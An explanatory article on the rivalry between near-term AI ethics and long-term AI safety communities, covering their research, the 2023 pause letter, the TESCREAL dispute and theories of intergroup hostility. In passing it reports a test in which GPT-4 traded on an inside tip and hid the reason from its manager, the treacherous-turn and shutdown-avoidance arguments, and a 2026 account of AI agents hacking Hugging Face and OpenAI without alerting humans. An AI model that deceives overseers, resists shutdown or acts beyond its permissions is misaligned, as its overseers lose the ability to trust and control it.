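# Rivalry between near-term and long-term AI safety advocates: causes, costs and attempts at cooperation

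## Who are the two communities and what do they disagree about?

Two communities of researchers and advocates warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI). The near-term camp, whose field most writers call AI ethics, prioritizes harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies. The long-term camp, whose field is called AI safety, prioritizes the catastrophe that much more capable systems might cause, up to human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that both camps support many of the same policies and think that technology companies rarely take their responsibilities seriously enough.

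They nonetheless get on badly. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought the two terms meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is exaggerated, though less than one would hope.

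### The near-term camp

The near-term camp grew out of studies of software that companies and public bodies were already using. From the mid-2010s, researchers documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. They drew on applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the study of how societies and technologies shape each other). The camp's members therefore study the setting in which people build and use a system as well as the system itself.

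Some problems studied in AI ethics hardly appear in AI safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers were almost alone in dealing with people who cannot appeal an automated decision, software that manages workers, and data collected without consent. Fairness is the main topic in AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva with Serena Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 it classed as ethics, 42% concerned fairness and discrimination and 23% privacy and surveillance.

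The field has two main conferences, both dating from 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Its organisations include the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay, also names Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil, and notes that many of the camp's leaders are women or people of colour. Timnit Gebru is perhaps the best known. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models ended her job, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue's (2026) guide for the US broadcaster NPR.

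Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, is a good example of the camp's work. It tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++ software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 images of government officials from three Nordic and three African countries (*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, 2021). The audit broke down the results by skin type and gender together, which no earlier study had done, according to Gebru's *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Gebru reports error rates of 0% to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and above 30% for darker-skinned women, a gap that a single average would have hidden.

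A later study of similar photographs also found that the same group fared worst, but concluded that skin type by itself had little effect on the errors, so the disparity is better established than its cause. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies updated their products after the audit was published and substantially narrowed the gaps.

### The long-term camp

The fear behind the long-term camp is older than the field of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fear its modern form.

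Three ideas from outside computer science shaped the camp. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It began with global poverty and now supplies the camp with much of its funding and staff. Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how communities interested in these ideas merged into one. Its members met on web forums, took careers advice from one another, forecast the arrival of powerful AI and entered prize competitions. Much of this happened outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the camp lost some of academia's strengths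 as a result, along with its drawbacks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of 2016, turned the philosophy into engineering. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems:

- harmful side effects of pursuing a goal;
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check;
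- exploration that does no damage while a system learns;
- reliable behaviour in conditions that differ from those of training.

The general aim is alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend.

The camp has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its researchers publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Their peer-reviewed work goes mostly to general machine-learning conferences. Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count concern interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red-teaming (attacks on a model to expose its failures) or alignment training. Only 28 deal with deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, which Silva finds surprising in a field that campaigns about catastrophic risks. But the count leaves out preprints and blog posts, so it probably understates the amount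 of work on these topics.

Well-known long-term safety advocates include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Kaste (2025) that time was running out to prevent a superhuman AI from destroying humanity. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on mathematical approaches to making advanced AI safe.

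One example of the camp's work is a 2023 test by Scheurer and colleagues, which Häggström cites. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, played a stock trader in a simulated firm. It received an inside tip, traded on it, and then hid the real reason from its manager. The episode was harmless, but researchers care about such results because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI whose aims conflict with ours would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Good conduct in ordinary tests would then prove little, so researchers have to construct situations in which deception would benefit the AI.

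### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things, although both labels suggest a disagreement about dates. The four are whether a problem comes from present systems or from much more advanced ones ("capabilities"), how far off its effects on society are ("impacts"), how well anyone understands it ("certainty"), and how large the harm could be ("extremity"). Each is a matter of degree. The table gives rough placements for three problems on all four.

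| Dimension | Racial bias in face analysis | Gradual loss of privacy norms | Loss of human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Present systems | Present systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate | Build up over decades | Within years on many recent forecasts, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | Measured in audits | Trend visible, outcome unclear | Disputed |
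| Extremity | Serious for those it affects | Society-wide | Up to extinction |

The middle column doesn't clearly fit either label because it involves today's technology and a distant effect. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research mostly there because others had neglected this area. They placed AI Now firmly under present systems and immediate effects, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI under long-run effects of systems at every level of capability.

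The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the actual dispute was whether work on the problem was important and feasible now. Seth Baum's alternative names, "presentists" and "futurists", still emphasize time.

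In 2020, a careful estimate by Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many forecasts had fallen below ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the term "long-term". *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how superintelligent AI could lead to extinction by the mid-2030s. Discrimination, which is classed as a near-term problem, will also continue in the long term.

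No other pair of names is much better. Calling only one side "ethics" is odd, since longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Calling only the other side "safety" implies that a wrongful arrest after a biased face match is not a safety matter for the person arrested. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the simplest definition of the field, which includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. By that definition, *Gender Shades* would be AI safety research. In practice, few people in either camp talk that way, and the old labels are still used as names for two groups of people.

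### The substantive disagreements

Bristow and colleagues consider disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI one of the roots of the dispute. Häggström makes the long-term camp's case as follows. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible mind, so a machine could surpass people at the skills needed to take power. Engineers may build such a machine before long. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so the machine will not care about human welfare unless its makers succeed in giving it that aim, and nobody yet has a convincing plan for doing so. Almost any goal would also give the machine reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).

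The near-term camp replies that this argument depends on assumptions about what AI can do, and that companies' marketing is a poor guide to this. Deployed systems often fail at the tasks their vendors advertise, and this camp thinks the pressing danger is that institutions rely on them anyway. Some critics went further and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", but events in 2026 contradicted that description. McQue's guide reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. Language models can evidently act on their own against their developers' wishes. The incident does not show whether this will lead to a loss of control that threatens humanity.

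The two communities also disagree about what evidence to rely on. Near-term researchers want evidence from people and from products in use, because that is where harm occurs and where theorists' assumptions are challenged. Long-term researchers answer that society has to act on theory, forecasts and tests of weaker systems, because conclusive proof would come too late and nobody would be left to study an extinction afterwards.

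The two communities' papers show this difference, though less sharply than their rhetoric does. In Silva's data, 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers rely on automated metrics. About 10% of ethics papers study human subjects, compared with 1% of safety papers. Silva also reports that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people, compared with 11% of safety papers. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coding rules did not count papers that mentioned only catastrophic risk.

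*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Respondents generally agreed that research with human subjects is valuable, though technical researchers valued it less than others did. Most of the sample came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so opinion in the wider field may be more divided.

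The camps also assign blame differently. The near-term camp argues that biased systems reproduce existing inequalities, and that developers who choose to build and sell them should answer for the result. Its remedies are as much institutional as technical, and include audits, liability, and a say for the people affected. The long-term camp argues that a disaster could happen without prejudice or ill will, because developers do not know how to give a powerful system the right goals, and competition between companies and states pushes each of them to go faster than it would alone. Roytburg and Miller describe the near-term camp's concern as a problem of justice and the long-term camp's as a problem of control. They also record a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" are often too vague to build into a model.

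The two camps also disagree about how much weight to give future people. Longtermists reason that extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent every later generation from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. Tegmark has said that after extinction all other issues "cease to even matter". The near-term camp starts from a duty to those who are worst off today. It objects that adding up harm across all humanity will always rank harm to a minority below a threat to everybody, however severe the former is, and asks who gave the people doing the sum the authority to define catastrophe.

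Silva quotes Hinton as an example, for saying that the replacement of humans by digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Häggström gives the full sentence, in which Hinton adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Short forecasts also make the argument less dependent on longtermism, because if the danger is ten years away, most of the people it would harm are already alive.

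The most bitter of these disputes may be over how far to trust AI companies. Near-term advocates observe that talk of extinction helps the industry because it makes products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and directs regulators towards future machines and away from copyright, wages and privacy. They can cite the companies' own safety rules, most of which set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for racial discrimination. Silva names the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developer Cohere as exceptions.

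Many in the long-term camp answer that people who care about safety should be involved when companies build the most powerful systems. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic on roughly that reasoning. The camp and Anthropic have close ties. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of the camp, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. But the camp is split over this approach. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

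### The other factions of 2026

By autumn 2026 the debate over AI included several groups besides the two camps, which McQue's guide describes. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible for the sake of medicine and prosperity. The "tech right" agrees and adds the nationalist argument that regulation would hand the lead to China. Its leading figures include the former White House adviser David Sacks and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, also argues against a slowdown. These groups oppose most of what both camps want.

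The populist right, whose best-known voices are Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, objects to AI over jobs, child safety, traditional values and corporate power. In September 2026 Bannon appeared with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions on AI.

The guide also divides the long-term camp into "safetyists", who do the research and call for regulation, and effective altruists, who mostly fund that work. This distinction is hard to maintain, since the guide puts Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner for two decades, among the effective altruists.

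Another group regards AI as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as rejecting both utopian and dystopian visions because these treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They share the near-term camp's doubts about superintelligence, but their thesis is about how technologies spread, and people can accept it without sharing that camp's politics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also fits neither camp. The Standard notes that he has spent years dismissing their warnings of existential danger as overblown.

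Other people belong to both communities. Sanders calls AI a tool of "oligarchs" against working people, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, and also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Among academics, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson have worked across the divide, and Häggström has tried to, though he admits his heart lies with AI safety. Such people may be more common than the public quarrel suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, but using the other camp's keywords does not show that an author accepts its priorities.

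## How did the disagreement become a public conflict?

The idea that machines might escape human control is nearly as old as AI research, but for decades most AI researchers kept away from it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would improve themselves and leave people far behind. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most of the field turned to narrow tasks, and some researchers avoided grander talk for fear of losing respectability. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) attributes the argument's revival to the striking results of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

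Baum thinks the book's sober tone, helped by warnings from celebrities, got people to take the fear of uncontrollable machines seriously. The book also provoked a backlash, at first largely from computer scientists. Andrew Ng said that worrying about future AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because the future was too uncertain to plan for. Oren Etzioni's objection, which drew the reply from Dafoe and Russell described earlier, was also about timing rather than discrimination.

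### The objections of 2016

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made that complaint in June 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an essay for the New York Times. She wrote that warnings by Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and she called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were already building into software.

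Her New York Times essay gave examples of bias in existing software. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Nikon's camera software had wrongly identified Asian people as blinking. ProPublica had found that a widely used program for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants. The company that made the program kept its formulas secret, so judges could do little to check its scores. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, whereas for people who already faced bias "the threats are here".

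Crawford's examples are good evidence that present harms were real and neglected, but they don't show that the conferences on superintelligence had taken anything away from work on those harms. Her remark about affluent white men also shifted the argument from the warnings to the people making them, and later critics took this much further.

In October 2016 Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, published a more measured version in *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. They described three usual ways of dealing with AI's social effects. Companies comply with rules and fix problems after an outcry, designers build users' values into a product, and theorists conduct thought experiments. They counted both machine takeover and the self-driving car that must choose whom to kill as thought experiments. They considered all three approaches valuable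 but insufficient. The car puzzle, for example, does not address whether money for self-driving cars would be better spent on public transport.

They proposed a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", which examines a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation, and allows the conclusion that nobody should build it. One of their cases was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in general but advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital had always put these patients straight into intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's training data as patients who needed further care. The two camps were still studying some of the same failures at this point, and a long-term safety researcher could have used this case to show how a system can learn the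 wrong lesson from its training.

Baum explained why the long-term camp was slow to take up Crawford's concerns. A longtermist might give racial bias in sentencing little weight because it may not much affect the long-term future. Baum, who was trying to reconcile the two sides, admitted that this view "can seem harsh" and found it ironic that longtermism and opposition to racial bias both rest on the principle that all lives count equally.

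### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. With the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. The title compares these models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper warned about the models' energy use, training data too vast for anyone to document, and fluent text that deceives readers into sensing a mind behind it.

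Google's managers objected to the paper, and Gebru's employment ended in December 2020. Google called this a resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her and has also connected her dismissal to her complaints about discrimination there. Google dismissed Mitchell early in 2021. The news story *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) describes all four authors as "pushed out of Google", but only Gebru and Mitchell were.

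The affair damaged the near-term camp's trust in ethics work done inside companies, though the evidence is mostly career moves and public statements. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to work independently of the industry. According to Time, DAIR has two lines of research, one on the poorly paid workers the industry depends on and the other on the ideologies of people trying to build human-level AI. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a smaller company.

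Distrust existed before Gebru left. In July 2020 Meredith Whittaker, a former AI ethics researcher at Google, tweeted that she had a joke about AI ethics, but that public relations, the lawyers and the Department of Defense had to approve it first. Gebru's departure five months later became a famous example for people who shared Whittaker's view.

Meanwhile, part of the long-term camp was moving closer to industry, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Near-term researchers had just seen a large company part with its best-known internal critics, so they had reason to doubt that another company would tolerate findings that hurt its products.

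### The complaints of 2022

The bad feeling was public by August 2022, when a Vox article described "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". The article said that people in AI ethics thought alignment researchers ignored real problems in favour of future ones that might never arise, and that they often did not know what ethics researchers worked on. Many alignment researchers, it said, thought that much of the ethics work at leading AI companies was glorified public relations, which spared the companies embarrassment but did not change the direction of AI development.

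Each complaint had some support from the side it was aimed at. For the first, the article cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that some people in long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. Many ethics researchers in companies agreed with the second complaint, that they had little influence, and blamed corporate cultures that did not take them seriously. In surveys, most AI ethics experts did not expect the leading companies to start putting moral concerns first. Alignment researchers also made the public-relations charge against one another, because some of them were building more powerful models in the name of safety.

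The complaint about public relations was thus about companies, and Gebru could have agreed with much of it, but nobody seems to have built on that potential agreement. *Vox* suggested that both groups felt they got too little public attention and so saw each other's projects as a threat. Research on rivalry between similar groups makes this explanation more precise.

### The pause letter and the reply

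OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute responded with an open letter dated March 22, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's staff consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations while writing it. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures.

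The signatories were more varied than critics sometimes implied. They included Musk and leading figures of the long-term camp such as Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the well-known language-model sceptic Gary Marcus.

The institute's letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper first among twelve works as evidence that systems "with human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" had argued nearly the opposite about intelligence, treating such descriptions of language models as part of the problem. On March 31 its four authors replied through DAIR (2023), accusing the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" and describing longtermism as a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of deployed systems.

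The practical demands of the two documents were closer than this language suggests.

| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Six-month pause above GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies will not agree | No explicit position; objects that speed is not the only choice |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, and people should always know when they encounter it |
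| Responsibility | Liability for harm caused by AI | Builders accountable for what their products put out |
| Scrutiny | Independent audits, certification, new regulators, tracking of large computing resources | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design |
| Labour | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Regulation to prevent exploitative labour practices |
| Research | Public funding for technical safety research | No demand |
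| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Nor academics who depend on industry money; a say for those most affected |

Both groups wanted binding regulation, some form of liability and labels on synthetic media, and the four wrote in their reply that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. A legislator could have put nearly everything in the table into one bill. The two groups seem furthest apart on the pause, but even there the four did not say that laboratories should carry on. They objected that the letter treated ever larger models as inevitable and only their pace as a choice, when companies were building them for profit and the law could direct those companies to other work.

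In their reply, the four were unfair to write that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". Their list of those harms included the spread of synthetic media, which the letter addressed in the watermarking recommendation they had just endorsed. They were right that the letter contained nothing on the exploitation of workers or the taking of data without consent, and it did not mention discrimination either. Their other complaint was about respect for the people they thought should have been heard, including migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had taken.

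The institute caused further offence with a footnote, which said that society had paused other technologies "with potentially catastrophic effects" and gave eugenics as an example. The four objected to the word "potentially", pointing out that eugenics had done real harm since the nineteenth century.

The institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It replied "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms, listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among those harms, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. It described the two sets of problems as "not mutually exclusive". This was a reasonable answer to the charge of indifference, but it appeared in an FAQ on the institute's website, while tens of thousands of people had signed the letter itself and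 newspapers had reported on it.

Other criticism concerned the letter's sponsor. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. It also reported that pranksters had signed the letter as Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping. The institute blamed an early leak of the letter and tightened its checks.

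No leading laboratory paused. The institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press member states to move faster on its own principles for AI ethics, which fits poorly with the idea that the letter drew attention away from ethics. Bristow and colleagues report that the exchange brought broader attention to the tension between the two fields, and that the perceived split still affects how much people working on AI trust one another.

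### The extinction statement and *Nature*

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely (Goudarzi, 2023).

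The *Statement on AI Extinction* was brief, which avoided some of the trouble that the pause letter had met. Its signatories did not have to agree on a pause or any other policy. On an effective altruism forum, one person who had signed the pause letter praised the statement because its short, simple text made it easier to build a broad coalition.

But this also made the sentence easy for companies to sign. Altman and Hassabis could endorse it without changing how they built or sold their products, and their signatures strengthened the near-term camp's suspicion that talk of extinction suited the industry. The sentence also ranked extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war without mentioning any harm AI was already doing. In June, Whittaker called the fear of extinction a "ghost story" that people were using to hijack the debate about regulation.

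*Nature* took the same side later that month, in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In passages quoted by Price (2024) in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issue. They also said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation.

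Price, a philosopher, was not a neutral judge, since he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and signed the pause letter. But his reply is the most careful of them. He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

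Seven people died on *Challenger*, and an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion. Price suggests that no one should accept a risk higher than roughly that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Those who would set the danger aside therefore bear the burden of showing that it is extremely improbable, and Price thinks that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to do so when scientists such as Russell believed otherwise. He considers the objection that such a rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities experts assign to an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

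This is a strong argument against the editorial's dismissal of the risk. It does not settle how to divide money or regulators' time between a possible catastrophe and harms that are certain, and Price wants both addressed together. His shuttle comparison also does not address the editors' point about motives. The *Challenger* engineers wanted to stop the launch, whereas some of the people who warned about extinction in May 2023 ran the companies building the technology and kept building it. Their warning could still be true, but the public had reason to ask what they hoped to gain by giving it.

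### The argument about TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres meanwhile developed a much broader attack. Torres had been a longtermist before turning against the movement. In 2023 the two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds;
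- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon;
- rationalism, in the sense of the online community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded;
- effective altruism and longtermism.

The term "TESCREAL" spread before the journal *First Monday* published the paper behind it in April 2024. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) noted that the *Financial Times* had already taken it up and that the investor Marc Andreessen had for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, Gebru and Torres ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can, became a dominant goal of AI research.

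*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, which is closely tied to the other six ideologies in the bundle and shares many adherents with them. Gebru and Torres also find eugenic attitudes in today's communities. Their evidence includes a preoccupation with IQ, offensive statements by leading figures, and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideologies have put tens of billions of dollars into them, and the two argue that this money helped to start the race for AGI.

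Gebru and Torres's other main argument is that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe because nobody can design adequate tests for it. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and such a system has no defined use. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. In their view, people who promise utopia from AGI and people who fear extinction from it are alike in treating AGI as the thing that matters. They also argue that a company that warns of extinction can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products.

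The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the acronym identifies something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. These shared assumptions do not show that they hold one ideology, and many effective altruists accept the argument about dangerous AI but reject transhumanism.

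Brennan also argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. Anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they are a longtermist, while people who doubt it will worry more about something else. Brennan says that the disturbing thought experiments Torres holds against longtermists are ordinary in academic ethics, and that Torres has found little evidence that anyone has acted on them. The two sides can even agree on policy, since Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposes.

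According to Wikipedia's article *TESCREAL*, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a left-wing technology think tank, called the TESCREAL concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. But in an effective altruism forum thread about Sennesh and Hughes's essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, one commenter thought the critics of effective altruism had found a real weakness. Some moral theories popular among effective altruists would in principle permit killing people to replace them with happier ones. The commenter saw the same problem in the practical question of how much risk of sudden death developers may impose on the living for the sake of a large future population.

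The historical argument is the weaker half of the paper. Common origins can explain why several groups use the same vocabulary, but they cannot show whether a powerful AI would escape control, and many people who fear that it would, including Hinton, came to that view through their work on the technology. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who pursues AGI holds these beliefs. This answers part of Brennan's complaint, but it also weakens the claim that the beliefs drive the race.

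The engineering argument does not depend on eugenics. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) later made a separate case, arguing that the idea of AGI is so contested that it prevents researchers from choosing specific and useful goals. Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen are among the paper's co-authors. The pause letter cites an earlier study that Dori-Hacohen co-wrote on present-day AI as a factor in existential risk.

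### What was new in 2023

The main arguments of 2023 were old. Crawford had called fear of superintelligence a distraction seven years earlier, in almost the same words that *Nature* used. The biggest change was the long-term camp's greater access to governments. At the White House workshops of 2016, which Crawford and Calo helped to run, many speakers stressed the need to focus on short-term concerns. As late as 2018, Baum advised people with long-term worries to emphasise near-term AI when dealing with policymakers, who were more interested in it. In 2023, as Price notes, officials in the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing extinction, and the president of the European Commission raised it before the European Parliament. The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. The near-term camp had lost its long-held advantage with policymakers,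 and it now had a concrete reason to fear the other side's success.

The dispute had also drawn more publicity, mostly because ChatGPT had created widespread public interest in AI. In August 2022 *Vox* had to explain the dispute to its readers, but by the following April it was international news.

The hostility was not new, but it became more personal. In 2016 Crawford and Calo still counted thought experiments about machine takeover among the valuable approaches. Seven years later *Nature* was comparing people who warned of such a takeover to conjurors, and Gebru and Torres were tracing their ideas to eugenics. Members of the long-term camp responded by accusing their critics of spreading conspiracy theories. By early 2024 prominent people on both sides had publicly accused the other side of bad faith, and it is harder to work with people after accusing them of that than after telling them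 their priorities are wrong.

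## Why do similar groups turn on each other?

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the AI ethics and AI alignment communities to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rebel groups in Monty Python's film *Life of Brian* that hate each other more than their shared enemy, the Romans. The rebel groups differ in little but name, but Aaronson went on to list important differences between the AI communities. He said that they have different worries, and that the ethics side is almost entirely on the political left, whereas alignment researchers are often centrists or libertarians.

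The camps may quarrel because they are alike and each needs to feel different, as the joke implies, or because they disagree about important things, as the list implies. Psychologists have studied the first explanation for about a century, mostly in groups that have nothing to do with technology.

### Freud and minor differences

Sigmund Freud called hostility between similar groups the "narcissism of minor differences". He took the idea from the anthropologist Ernest Crawley and returned to it several times between 1917 and 1930. His examples were neighbouring peoples, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese, or the English and the Scots. He reasoned that people are attached to their own ways, so a neighbour who is nearly the same but does a few things differently seems to be criticising them. He later added that feuding with neighbours gives a group a fairly harmless outlet for aggression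 and helps its members stick together.

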